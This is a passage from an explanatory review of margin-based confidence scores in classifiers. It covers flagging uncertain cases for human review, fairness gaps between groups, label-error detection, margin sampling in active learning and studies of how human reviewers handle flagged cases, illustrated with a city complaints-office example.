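Shin and Kim tested each of five networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual photographs, for 385 combinations. CANARY ranked errors at least as well as the top score did in 382 of them by their main measure, and in 379 by AUROC. Where CANARY's AUROC was lower, the difference was at most .0002.

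However, average AUROC rose by only .001 for the network whose top score already worked well and .009 for one whose top score worked less well. The distance check is also best used alongside the top score, since several older distance-based detectors did much worse than the top score when used alone. On the first network, three of them had an average AUROC below .50, which is worse than guessing. CANARY is therefore a low-risk improvement, but it probably still misses most of the confident errors that the top score misses.

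The distance check needs only about 0.6 GB of stored features and 50 microseconds per image. But it also needs access to the network's internal features, which an office that rents a classifier may not have. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that it misses images that look typical of the wrong category. If the pothole letter reads like a typical tenant's letter, the distance check will pass it too.

### Why flagging can widen gaps between groups

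Misleading cues affect some groups of cases more than others. Research on how this affects flagging largely goes back to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which tested classifiers of hair colour, toxic comments, birds, chest X-rays and sentence pairs. The study divided each dataset by category and by a known misleading cue. Four of the five tasks had two categories, so the results for the top score on those four also hold for the margin.

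As the classifiers flagged more cases, their average accuracy on the unflagged ones rose in all five tasks. The results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. On hair colour, its accuracy fell as the classifier flagged more. On sentence pairs, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier flagged half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each decision has a signed logit margin, positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. In each of three groups, these signed margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the office flags every case whose logit margin is below 1.

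| Average signed margin | Accuracy with no flags | Coverage | Accuracy on unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.50 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In the last group, wrong decisions tend to have larger margins than right ones, so flagging removes too many right ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, flagging raises a group's accuracy if the accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. The middle group improves but falls further behind the first.

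They also compared each classifier with a group-agnostic reference, which has the same numbers of right and wrong unflagged decisions but draws them at random regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference for the lowest-accuracy group. An office that looked only at its overall selective risk would miss this, because that risk is the same for the classifier and the reference.

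### Waterbirds and NICO++

Sahoo and colleagues asked whether another confidence score would flag groups more evenly. They used OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the LAION image collection, and SigLIP, all without further training. They chose thresholds on validation images, aiming for 80% coverage, and applied them to two test collections. Waterbirds has 5,794 images of land and water birds, each on a land or water background. NICO++ has 17,775 photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, rock and dim light.

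The coverage gap is overall coverage minus the coverage of the group with the most flags. Each table cell gives the result for the margin, then for the maximum logit. Error rates are for unflagged images only.

| Collection and model | Coverage gap, points | Error in the worst group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 and 4.2 | 28.1% and 26.1% | 9.8% and 12.2% |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 and 4.0 | 25.7% and 25.4% | 7.3% and 9.2% |
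| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 and 6.2 | 5.3% and 7.1% | 1.5% and 3.0% |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 and 6.4 | 11.3% and 16.7% | 6.6% and 10.9% |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 and 4.7 | 8.8% and 15.4% | 5.2% and 9.3% |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 and 5.3 | 2.6% and 9.1% | 1.9% and 5.8% |

On Waterbirds, the margin's coverage gaps were 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as those of the maximum logit. Birds on an unusual background tended to get smaller margins, even when the model classified them correctly. The maximum logit also depends on the average of the top two logits, which varies less with the background. But the maximum logit's overall error was 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points higher, and the differences in worst-group error could be due to chance.

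For OpenAI's CLIP, the extra flags for a difficult group didn't remove enough of its errors to justify them. After flagging by margin, the worst group still had an error rate of 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the group-agnostic reference.

On NICO++, the maximum logit raised error too much to justify its mixed effect on the coverage gap. It reduced the gap for two models and slightly widened it for the third, while raising error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points and overall error by about 4 points. Sahoo and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the text descriptions and used larger versions of CLIP. The maximum logit had the smaller coverage gap in all 30 Waterbirds variants and the higher worst-context error in all 10 NICO++ variants.

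### Comparing a score with a lottery

A narrower coverage gap isn't impressive in itself, because an office could eliminate the gap by choosing letters for review at random. Every group would then have the same coverage on average, but the flags would find errors only by luck. Sahoo and colleagues used this idea as a baseline. They converted each margin into a percentile between 0 and 1 and mixed it with a random number U from the same range:

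score = (1 − λ) × percentile + λ × U

The mixture combines the margin with random noise, where λ = 0 gives the margin alone and λ = 1 gives a purely random score. The comparison used 11 values of λ, with 20 random draws for each. A rival score is no better than adding noise to the margin if some mixture's coverage gap and overall error are both no larger than the rival's and at least one is smaller.

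The maximum logit passed this test in the main Waterbirds comparisons, where its error was 2.1 to 3.3 points below that of a mixture with the same gap. On NICO++, it failed for OpenAI's CLIP, and its error for the other two models was within 0.4 points of the mixtures' error. It also failed in four of the Waterbirds variants, mostly with a larger LAION model.

The study covers only two collections, and its groups are backgrounds and contexts, not people. An office can still use its method, partly because measuring a coverage gap requires knowing each item's group but not its correct class. Suppose 20% of the post is handwritten, and when a handwritten letter and a typed one are paired at random, the handwritten letter has the larger margin 35% of the time. Under Sahoo and colleagues' formula, the shortfall in coverage for handwritten letters, averaged over all coverage levels, is (1 − .20)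 × (.50 − .35), or 12 percentage points.

### Patients with short records

Jiang and colleagues' rare-disease program marks a patient's top-ranked diagnosis as confident if the margin is large enough. They found that it did so for none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but for 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen.

The difference in accuracy was much smaller. The first diagnosis was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings and 24.0% of those with eight to eleven. About 42 of the 217 therefore had a correct first diagnosis that could not receive the mark, because the margin grows with the number of recorded findings. This excludes patients at their first appointment and those whose clinics don't record findings in detail.

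Correcting for the number and type of findings would reduce this dependence, but would lower accuracy in the most confident tenth of ultra-rare cases by at least ten percentage points. Caution is also warranted with short records. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, accuracy in the most confident tenth fell from 82.8% to 62.4%. With half deleted, it fell to 39.8%.

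### Thresholds for each group, other scores and more data

An office has to decide what to equalise before it chooses a remedy. A flag delays a letter but also brings human attention, so a group with more flags may be better or worse off. In the rare-disease program, an unmarked patient loses only an endorsement.

Unequal flagging can also reflect real differences in difficulty. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly, and used a single threshold that flagged about 20% of predictions. The rate was 19–22% for every gender group, but it was 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper doesn't treat this as unfair, because it found no group that was flagged more than the difficulty of predicting its answers would justify. Equal rates would require a separate threshold for each year group.

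Separate thresholds for each group can equalise coverage exactly, but they may leave more errors. Suppose 800 of the office's 1,000 daily letters are typed and 200 are handwritten, and a single threshold flags 64 typed letters and 56 handwritten ones. Flagging 12% of each group instead means 96 typed letters and 24 handwritten ones, which moves 32 reviews from handwritten letters to typed ones. If 10 of the 32 handwritten letters no longer reviewed are misclassified, but only 3 of the 32 typed letters added, people who write by hand get faster decisions but 10 more wrong ones, and the office misses 7 more errors overall.

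The office also has to know each letter's group when it decides, which is easy for handwriting but may be unlawful or intrusive for ethnicity or health. Equal coverage can be arranged without more labelled cases. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, use only unlabelled cases to adjust an existing classifier so that it meets limits on both unfairness and flagging. The adjusted classifier meets those limits however good the original is, but its accuracy depends on the original. Equal error rates are harder to arrange because they require labelled cases from each group, often several hundred per group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that flagging by confidence affects small subgroups disproportionately, and that most methods check fairness only for broad groups.

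Changing the confidence score doesn't require knowing anyone's group, but the NICO++ results show that it can raise errors for everyone, including the group it was meant to help. Before switching, an office should test a new score on its own letters and compare it with the lottery.

Better training addresses the cause more directly. Jones and colleagues retrained their classifiers to minimise the loss in whichever group had the highest loss. Accuracy became much more similar across groups, and flagging then improved accuracy in the worst group at about the same rate as in the group-agnostic reference, though small gaps remained on birds and X-rays. The method needs group labels for training but not for use. If the office can label a few thousand past letters by group, this is probably the best of the three remedies, because it also reduces the errors that no flag would catch. For short medical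 records, a clinic may do better to record more findings before relying on the program's confidence.

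## Using flagged cases to debug a classifier

Reviewers decide each flagged complaint individually, but looking at many of them together can also help a developer find a fault in the classifier, its training data or the list of departments. Fixing that fault once is better than having reviewers correct the same mistake every day.

### Sorting flags by their top two categories

The procedure has five steps:

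1. Group the flagged complaints by leader and runner-up.
2. Count each group and compare it with the number of complaints that went to each department.
3. Read a random sample from each group.
4. Write down one cause for each complaint in the sample.
5. Fix the most common cause, retrain the classifier and count again.

Suppose the office receives 1,000 complaints in a day and flags the 120 with margins below .35. The figures in this example are invented.

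| Leader | Complaints | Flags, by runner-up | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 500 | Noise 46, Roads 9 | 11% |
| Noise | 200 | Housing 22, Roads 14 | 18% |
| Roads | 300 | Noise 21, Housing 8 | 10% |

In the largest group of flagged cases, Housing scores highest and Noise second, partly because Housing gets half of all complaints. Decisions for Noise are flagged at the highest rate.

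Before reading, the developer can ignore which department leads and merge the groups into three pairs. The developer then reads 20 letters from each of the two larger pairs and all 17 from the smallest, and chooses among five causes:

- Overlapping definitions: the office's written rules support both departments.
- Wrong training labels: the letter is clear, but similar letters in the training data have conflicting labels.
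- Missing information: a person who reads the same text can't choose either.
- Missing category: no department on the list handles the problem.
- Too few examples: the letter is clear and similar training letters have the right label, but there are very few of them.

The developer also has to look up the most similar training letters, because the flagged letter alone doesn't show whether the training labels are wrong.

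| Pair | Flags | Read | Overlapping definitions | Wrong labels | Missing information | Missing category | Too few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Noise | 68 | 20 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Noise and Roads | 35 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Housing and Roads | 17 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Scaling each row up to its full group gives an estimate of about 46 of the 120 flags caused by overlapping definitions, 25 by wrong labels, 21 by too few examples, 19 by missing information and 9 by a missing category. These figures are rough. For example, the 11 in 20 for Housing and Noise has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

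Most of those 11 letters are about machinery in buildings, such as boilers and lifts. A noisy lift fits both Housing's rule, "faults in buildings", and Noise's rule, "disturbance from sound", so more training won't help until a manager decides which department handles it. If staff still disagree after reading a clear rule, the cause is genuine disagreement rather than a gap in the rules. The ten wrong labels are on letters about lorries idling outside shops, which one clerk labelled Roads and everyone else labelled Noise. The seven letters with no suitable department are about rubbish dumped outside flats. For the letters with missing information, the office could add a question to its complaint form, such as whether the damage is on private land.

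Some faults don't produce small margins, so the developer should read some unflagged letters too. For example, if all the clerks had labelled the lorry letters Roads, those letters would have wide margins, as case R does. A drop in flags after retraining doesn't prove that the classifier improved, because the scale of its logits may have changed. Accuracy on a separate set of letters with carefully checked labels is a better test.

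### Why the top two scores are close

Reading goes faster if the developer knows which words produced the close scores. Some simple classifiers compute each department's logit by adding up a weight for every word in the letter. The logit margin is then the sum of the differences between the two departments' weights. In case A, the words might contribute as follows:

| Word | Housing weight minus Noise weight |
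|---|---|
| boiler | +1.90 |
| wall | +0.40 |
| night | −0.90 |
| rattles | −0.97 |
| Total | +0.43 |

Removing "wall" leaves Housing just ahead, by .03. Removing "boiler" gives −1.47 and puts Noise in the lead.

*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of removal to explain decisions. The method looks for the smallest change to a case that reverses the classifier's decision. It needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it also works for complex models. The researchers developed it with a hospital that wanted to predict which patients it would admit, based partly on their medications. Their program groups patients whose decisions depend on the same medications and shows the classifier's accuracy for each group. Similarly, the office could group its 68 Housing and Noise flags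 by the word whose removal changes the top class, which would bring the boiler letters together before anyone read them.

*Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) shows which regions of an image could belong to either of two categories. The method first calculates how much each location contributes to each category's score and to a measure of the image's difficulty. For every pair of categories that both score highly at a location, it multiplies the two category contributions by the difficulty contribution. The explanation highlights the regions where this product is large and names the pair.

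A highlighted region can show features shared by two categories that the classifier didn't choose. In one photograph that the network classified as a pelagic cormorant, a region contained black legs and a fan-shaped black tail, which common ravens and white-necked ravens share. This gives a developer more detail than the margin, which compares only the top two categories for the whole image. Wang and Vasconcelos found that the highlighted regions tended to contain features that several categories share. They suggest that developers could use the regions to decide which images to collect, but the regions' accuracy alone isn't evidence that developers would find faults faster.

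Developers can also look for patterns across all the borderline cases. *Trinary Tools for Continuously Valued Binary Classifiers* (Gleicher, Yu and Chen, 2022) presents CBoxer, a program that divides the scores of a two-category classifier into positive, unsure and negative. A developer can select the unsure cases and see how they differ from the rest. In an example with a heart disease classifier, about 20% of patients had scores in the unsure range. The classifier's errors were evenly distributed between the sexes, but men were far more likely to have unsure scores, which a check of the errors alone would have missed. Developers can also use CBoxer to select confident mistakes, such as the extremely low scores that a rival classifier gave to many patients who had the disease.

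### Finding wrong labels in the training data

A developer could also search the training data for examples with small margins, which may have wrong labels. Dligach and Palmer (2011), in *Reducing the Need for Double Annotation*, tested this on 58,728 uses of 200 English verbs, each labelled with the verb's meaning. For example, "assume" can mean to accept something as true or to take on a role. Two people had labelled each use, and a third had settled their disagreements. The first person's label was wrong about 7% of the time, and Dligach and Palmer wanted to know whether a second person had to check every label.

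They trained a classifier on nine-tenths of the first person's labels and scored the remaining tenth, repeating this until every use had a score. They then compared two ways to choose labels for a second check, taking either the 20% of uses with the smallest margins or every use where the classifier disagreed with the person.

| Labels chosen for a second check | Share of all labels | Share of chosen labels that were wrong | Share of all errors found |
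|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margins | 20.0% | 10.6% | 37.9% |
| Classifier disagrees | 16.9% | 23.8% | 60.3% |
| Either | 30.5% | 14.7% | 75.1% |

Checking a random fifth of the labels would have found about 20% of the errors, and checking the fifth chosen by margin found nearly twice as many. Simple disagreement found far more errors with fewer checks. Adding the margin to disagreement still raised the share of errors found by about 15 percentage points, while adding the same number of labels at random would have raised it by only 6 or 7. When Dligach and Palmer increased the share of labels chosen by margin to 40%, the combined method sent 46% of labels for a second check. A classifier trained on the resulting labels was 84.06% accurate, compared with 84.18% when a second person had checked every label.

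*Annotation Error Detection* (2022) compares the margin with many other detectors on nine text datasets. Its main measure for ranked lists is average precision, which is high when wrong labels are near the top. A random order has an average precision about equal to the share of wrong labels. The last column below shows the results of ranking labels by the class score of the assigned label, lowest first.

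| Dataset | Source of errors | Share wrong | Margin | Score of assigned label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel queries (ATIS) | random changes | 4.8% | .06 | .87 |
| Parts of speech (GUM) | random changes | 5.0% | .05 | .98 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | people | 2.0% | .05 | .28 |
| Names in news (CoNLL-2003) | people | 4.8% | .06 | .17 |
| Currency queries (Forex) | people | 7.8% | .25 | .70 |

The assigned label's score did better than the margin on all nine datasets. On the three with random changes, the margin did about as well as chance. On the six with human errors, it scored 1.3 to 3.2 times the chance level, probably because people make more mistakes on hard examples.

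*Annotation Error Detection* suggests that the margin does badly at finding label errors because it ignores the assigned label. The margin detector in nessie, a software package for finding such errors, requires only a table of class probabilities. Suppose a clerk labels a training letter about damp as Roads, and a classifier trained on other letters gives its top class .97, the next class .02 and Roads .01. The margin is .95, too high for the letter to be flagged, but the low score for Roads suggests that the label is wrong.

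*Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) points out that a low score for the assigned label may reflect the model's own limits rather than a labelling error. Common labelling mistakes are also hard to detect because the classifier learns them. In CoNLL-2003, people labelled some sports teams as places and others as organisations, and inconsistencies of this kind made up about three-quarters of the errors that few detectors found.

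### Margins during training

A neural network can eventually memorise a wrong label, so the score after training may hide the mistake. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, instead track each example while the network trains. After each pass through the data, they calculate

training margin = logit of the assigned category − highest logit of any other category

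The area under the margin is the average training margin over all the passes. Unlike the margin at prediction time, the training margin can be negative, because the assigned category may not have the highest score.

Suppose a clerk mislabels a letter about a loud party as Housing. Many correctly labelled party letters train the network to classify such letters as Noise, while this letter's label trains the network to classify it as Housing.

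| Pass | Housing logit (assigned) | Highest other logit | Training margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |

By the fourth pass the network has memorised the label, and Housing scores well above the other classes. The average margin is still −0.375, so the letter remains suspicious.

Hard examples with correct labels can also have negative averages, so a threshold of zero isn't safe. Pleiss and colleagues find a threshold by creating labels that are certain to be wrong. With 8,000 training letters and three departments, the office would assign 2,000 random letters to a fake fourth department. It would train the network for about half the usual time, to give it less chance to memorise the labels, and find the average below which 99% of the fake-labelled letters fall. Any other letter at or below that value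 is suspect. The office would then check those 2,000 letters in a second run, with the fake label given to different letters.

On CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% of the labels changed at random, removing the suspects cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. Training on only the correctly labelled photographs gave 9.7%. The gains were smaller without added errors. On CIFAR-100, removing 13% of the training photographs lowered the test error by 1.2 percentage points. The method also removes ambiguous photographs, so fewer than 13% of the labels may have been wrong. An office with few wrong labels should therefore expect a modest gain and check the suspects before discarding them. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) applies the method to models built from many decision trees, so it doesn't require a neural network.

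### Margin sampling

About 21 of the office's 120 flags came from having too few similar training letters. The remedy is to label more letters, and the margin can help choose which ones. This is margin sampling, a form of active learning, in which the model's own scores determine which examples people label next:

1. Train the classifier on the letters that already have labels.
2. Score a large pool of unlabelled letters.
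3. Ask staff to label the letters with the smallest margins, perhaps 50 at a time.
4. Add them to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

*Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (2019) credits the definition of the margin in this method to Scheffer and colleagues, who published it in 2001.

In the largest comparison here, *Is margin all you need?* (2022), Bahri, Jiang and colleagues trained neural networks on 69 datasets of tabular data (rows and columns). In one test, they started with 100 labels and added 50 per round. After three rounds, margin sampling was more accurate than random selection on all 38 datasets where the two differed significantly. It was also slightly better than choosing by top score or entropy, and no newer method clearly beat it. The average relative gain over random selection was only 1% to 3%, so if random selection gave 80% accuracy,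 margin sampling would give about 81% or 82%.

Bahri and colleagues also stress that margin sampling has no settings to tune. An office can't easily compare several methods on its own letters, because each method would select different ones and staff would have to label them all.

The 2026 results are broadly similar. *probly* (2026) tested many methods on two tabular datasets and found that none beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most didn't even beat that network with random selection. On CIFAR-10, averages of several networks did better than a single network with margin sampling, but mainly because they were better classifiers. They matched it even with randomly selected labels. *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026), a study of fruit-picking robots, found that margin and entropy sampling helped most when there were few labels, and that the differences between methods shrank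 as the starting set grew.

A common objection is that margin sampling wastes labels on near-duplicates. It scores every letter separately, so if 30 tenants send almost the same letter about one boiler, it may choose all 30. Researchers have proposed several ways to make each batch more varied:

- *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* trains several models on random resamples of the labelled data and uses each example's smallest margin across them.
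- *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) first selects uncertain examples, then groups them and chooses from different groups.
- *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (2026) combines the margin with a measure based on how common a text's words are.

Bahri and colleagues tested several such methods, including resampled models, and found no clear advantage over the plain margin with batches of 10, 50 or 200. They argue that small batches and frequent retraining already reduce the problem, because the classifier learns from one batch before choosing the next. This is convincing for small batches, but they didn't test the batches of 100,000 or more that some of the alternatives were designed for. An office with many copied letters can remove near-duplicates from the pool first.

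Margin sampling may also choose letters that will always be ambiguous, such as case M, which belongs to two departments. More labels won't separate its top two scores. Even so, *probly* found that measures that included ambiguity did better than measures of only the model's lack of knowledge, which should be the better way to choose letters in theory. It attributes this to ambiguity being high near decision boundaries, where new labels are useful. It also warns that the ranking of methods can change a lot between datasets.

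A more serious problem arises when the first classifier is poor. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) argues that margin sampling can then be less efficient than random selection. Its tests used datasets with at least 100 features and starting sets no larger than a quarter of the number of features. They also excluded examples that a linear classifier couldn't fit, so noisy labels can't explain the result. A likely explanation is that the early boundary is in the wrong place, which makes the examples closest to it a poor choice. Bahri and colleagues still found gains when they started with only 30 labels, so a small starting set doesn't always cause trouble. But a classifier that counts thousands of different words has many features, so the office would be wise to start with a fairly large random sample.

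The office also needs to set aside a random sample of labeled letters for testing. Letters with small margins are harder than average, so a test set made from them would understate the classifier's accuracy and give a misleading threshold.

### What to do with a flagged record

Once the developer finds a suspicious training letter, the office must decide what to do with it. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five possible outcomes for data that software extracts from scientific papers. Its flags come from checks on units, physical laws and agreement between sources, not from class margins, but the outcomes also suit the complaints office.

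| Outcome | When to use it | Example from the office |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | There is a good explanation for the flag | A boiler letter is close, but its label follows the new rule |
| Repair | Someone has identified and verified the correction | A lorry letter changes from Roads to Noise |
| Hold | Nobody can decide yet | A lift letter waits for the manager's decision |
| Reduce its weight | The office must use the record before a review | A doubtful letter counts half as much in training |
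| Reject | The record breaks a firm rule | A scan is blank |

Manoj and colleagues record a reason for every value they hold or reject, and when they repair a value, they keep the original. In their latest run, the software accepted 414 of 816 values, held 215 and rejected 187. Counting the reasons showed that nearly half of the held or rejected values had a corrupted, missing or unrecognised label. The office can use its own records in the same way to find recurring faults.

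Values that passed the checks could still be wrong. Manoj and colleagues audited 112 accepted values from three papers and found that 30 were defective.

They also warn that a model can't distinguish an error from a genuine but unusual case, so a record should never be deleted just because a model flagged it. The same applies to small margins. If the office deleted every training letter with close scores, it would lose many correct examples of its hardest complaints. The retrained classifier might then give similar letters wide margins, and reviewers would no longer see them.

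## What human reviewers do with flagged cases

Sending a flagged complaint to a person helps only if that person gets it right. Researchers usually estimate the benefit by taking decisions people made independently on the same cases and substituting them for the classifier's decisions wherever it would have flagged the case. This assumes that reviewers decide flagged cases as well as they would if no AI were involved.

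The total number of mistakes depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose the city office flags 120 of its 1,000 daily complaints, and the classifier gets 3% of the other 880 wrong, or about 26. If reviewers get 95% of the flagged complaints right, they make 6 mistakes, for a total of 32. If they get only 70% right, they make 36 mistakes, for a total of 62. Accuracy of 70% is plausible if complaints that are hard for the classifier are also hard for people, or if the flag itself changes how people decide.

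### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The clinicians treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, which is treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which is treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of these, so the clinicians made three yes-or-no decisions for each patient.

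Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The second group first had to confirm that the message meant neither yes nor no.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, rather than a margin, to choose which scores to withhold. Of the model's 135 predictions for 45 patients, they withheld 28, about one in ten of which was right. Both groups could see the other 107, which were about 91% accurate. The table covers only decisions on the 28 unreliable predictions.

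| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the bad predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them restored 5 of those points. The rate of unneeded treatment returned almost exactly to its level without AI, but the rate of missed treatment stayed 11 points above its own. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

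Some clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the earlier check. The visible scores for the other causes may also have drawn attention away from the withheld one. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. This comparison is exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

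The rise in missed treatments over the level without AI is statistically significant, but the remaining 7-point gap in accuracy is not. The paper doesn't test the 5-point recovery separately. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference from them. The safest conclusion comes from comparing the two randomised groups, which avoids this problem. Withholding bad predictions reduced unneeded treatments by 14 points but left missed treatments about the same.

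A margin would choose much less well than known diagnoses do, so the clinician study tests withholding under nearly ideal conditions.

Simulations can miss effects like these. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency department decisions using records from two hospitals. The simulated clinicians sometimes accepted a prediction they could see, and otherwise kept the decision in the records. Hiding unreliable predictions led to better decisions than the clinicians made alone, as long as the model was more accurate than they were. But the simulated clinicians couldn't become less willing to treat after reading that the model had abstained. Brown and colleagues accept that a real system would need research on how clinicians respond.

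### Telling reviewers about the flag

A flag can also make people more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A classifier had deferred all 80 photographs to a person, and the researchers selected them so that the classifier was right on about half. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four messages. The paper gives the accuracy for two of the messages, and the other two can be calculated from its averages.

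| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the flag | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people about the flag raised their accuracy, perhaps because they concentrated harder on photographs they knew were difficult. Showing them the classifier's prediction lowered their accuracy. When people didn't know about the flag, a correct prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already agreed with the classifier on most of the photographs it got right, so there were fewer answers for a correct prediction to change.

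At those rates, showing the prediction helps only if the classifier is right on more than 8.7/(8.7 + 5.1), or 63%, of flagged cases. The classifier was right on 57.7% of the photographs that the system deferred in its full test set, so hiding its prediction would still have been slightly better. An office can make the same calculation after a small trial with its own reviewers.

The experiment also supports the concern that people and classifiers find the same cases hard. When participants couldn't see the classifier's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Weighting these figures by the classifier's 57.7% accuracy gives the participants an overall accuracy of about 60%, only two points better than the classifier. Individual volunteers labelling ordinary photographs from the same project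 were right about 96% of the time. A reviewer's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on flagged cases.

The participants were online workers with brief training, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold elsewhere. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the flag. Each photograph came with only one question, so a deferral left no other predictions to distract people, unlike in the clinician study. Choosing a department for a complaint is also a single question. But if the office's program also predicted urgency and whether to send an inspector, hiding only one of the three predictions could cause the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found.

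### Hotline staff with wrong scores

Experienced staff can sometimes recognise bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A program shows them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labels some high-risk calls "mandatory", which means staff need a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. A software fault made the program show wrong scores for some calls, so the researchers could see how staff responded.

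Staff chose to investigate 57% of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls labelled mandatory. Some of the mislabelled calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, because calls with a high displayed score usually had a fairly high correct score too.

Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been sound, since more than half of the underestimated calls they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

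De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did well because they could still use the call and the county's records, and had learned the job before the program existed. The office should likewise give reviewers the whole letter and any earlier correspondence, not just a summary and a score. But the fault at the hotline mainly corrupted data that staff could look up, whereas a reviewer may have no extra information to settle an ambiguous letter like case A. New reviewers who have only worked with the classifier may also find its mistakes harder to recognise.

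### Short lists of candidates

A reviewer can see a short list of possible categories instead of one prediction. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a preregistered trial with 450 people. The participants identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. They worked without help, with the classifier's top three categories, or with a conformal list, which is longer when the classifier is less certain.

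The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that each contained the right answer about equally often. The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 categories. On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed lists or no help. Neither kind of list made them consistently faster.

This is good evidence for conformal lists when people see every case, but weaker evidence for using them on flagged cases alone. The lists helped most when they contained a single category, which is when the classifier was most certain. An office that sends only close cases to reviewers would rarely show them a single-category list.

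On two of the three tasks, the classifier alone was also more accurate than people with any kind of help, so adding a person would have made those decisions less accurate. For emotions, the classifier was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed lists.

The trial also shows how lists can anchor people. Participants knew how often the list contained the right answer and could choose any category.

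| Task | Top three: answer on list | Top three: person chose from list | Conformal: answer on list | Conformal: person chose from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 97% | 94.1% | 95% |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 94% | 91.8% | 92% |
| Names | 98.3% | 99% | 98.2% | 99% |

For objects, the top three left out the right answer 5% of the time, but people chose something outside the list only 3% of the time. So they chose from the list in at least two-fifths of the cases where it left out the right answer. A list that includes the right answer 95% of the time overall may include it less often for flagged cases, since the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases.

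*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a conformal list is poorly defined, and that it is unclear how the list's effects compare with those of other ways to show uncertainty. A list that contains Housing and Noise doesn't show the reviewer whether the two are almost tied or one is far ahead.

### What to put on the screen

The office could show reviewers the flag alone, the two leading departments, or all the scores. Each display suits some cases better than others.

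| Display | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | "Please check this letter" | "Please check this letter" |
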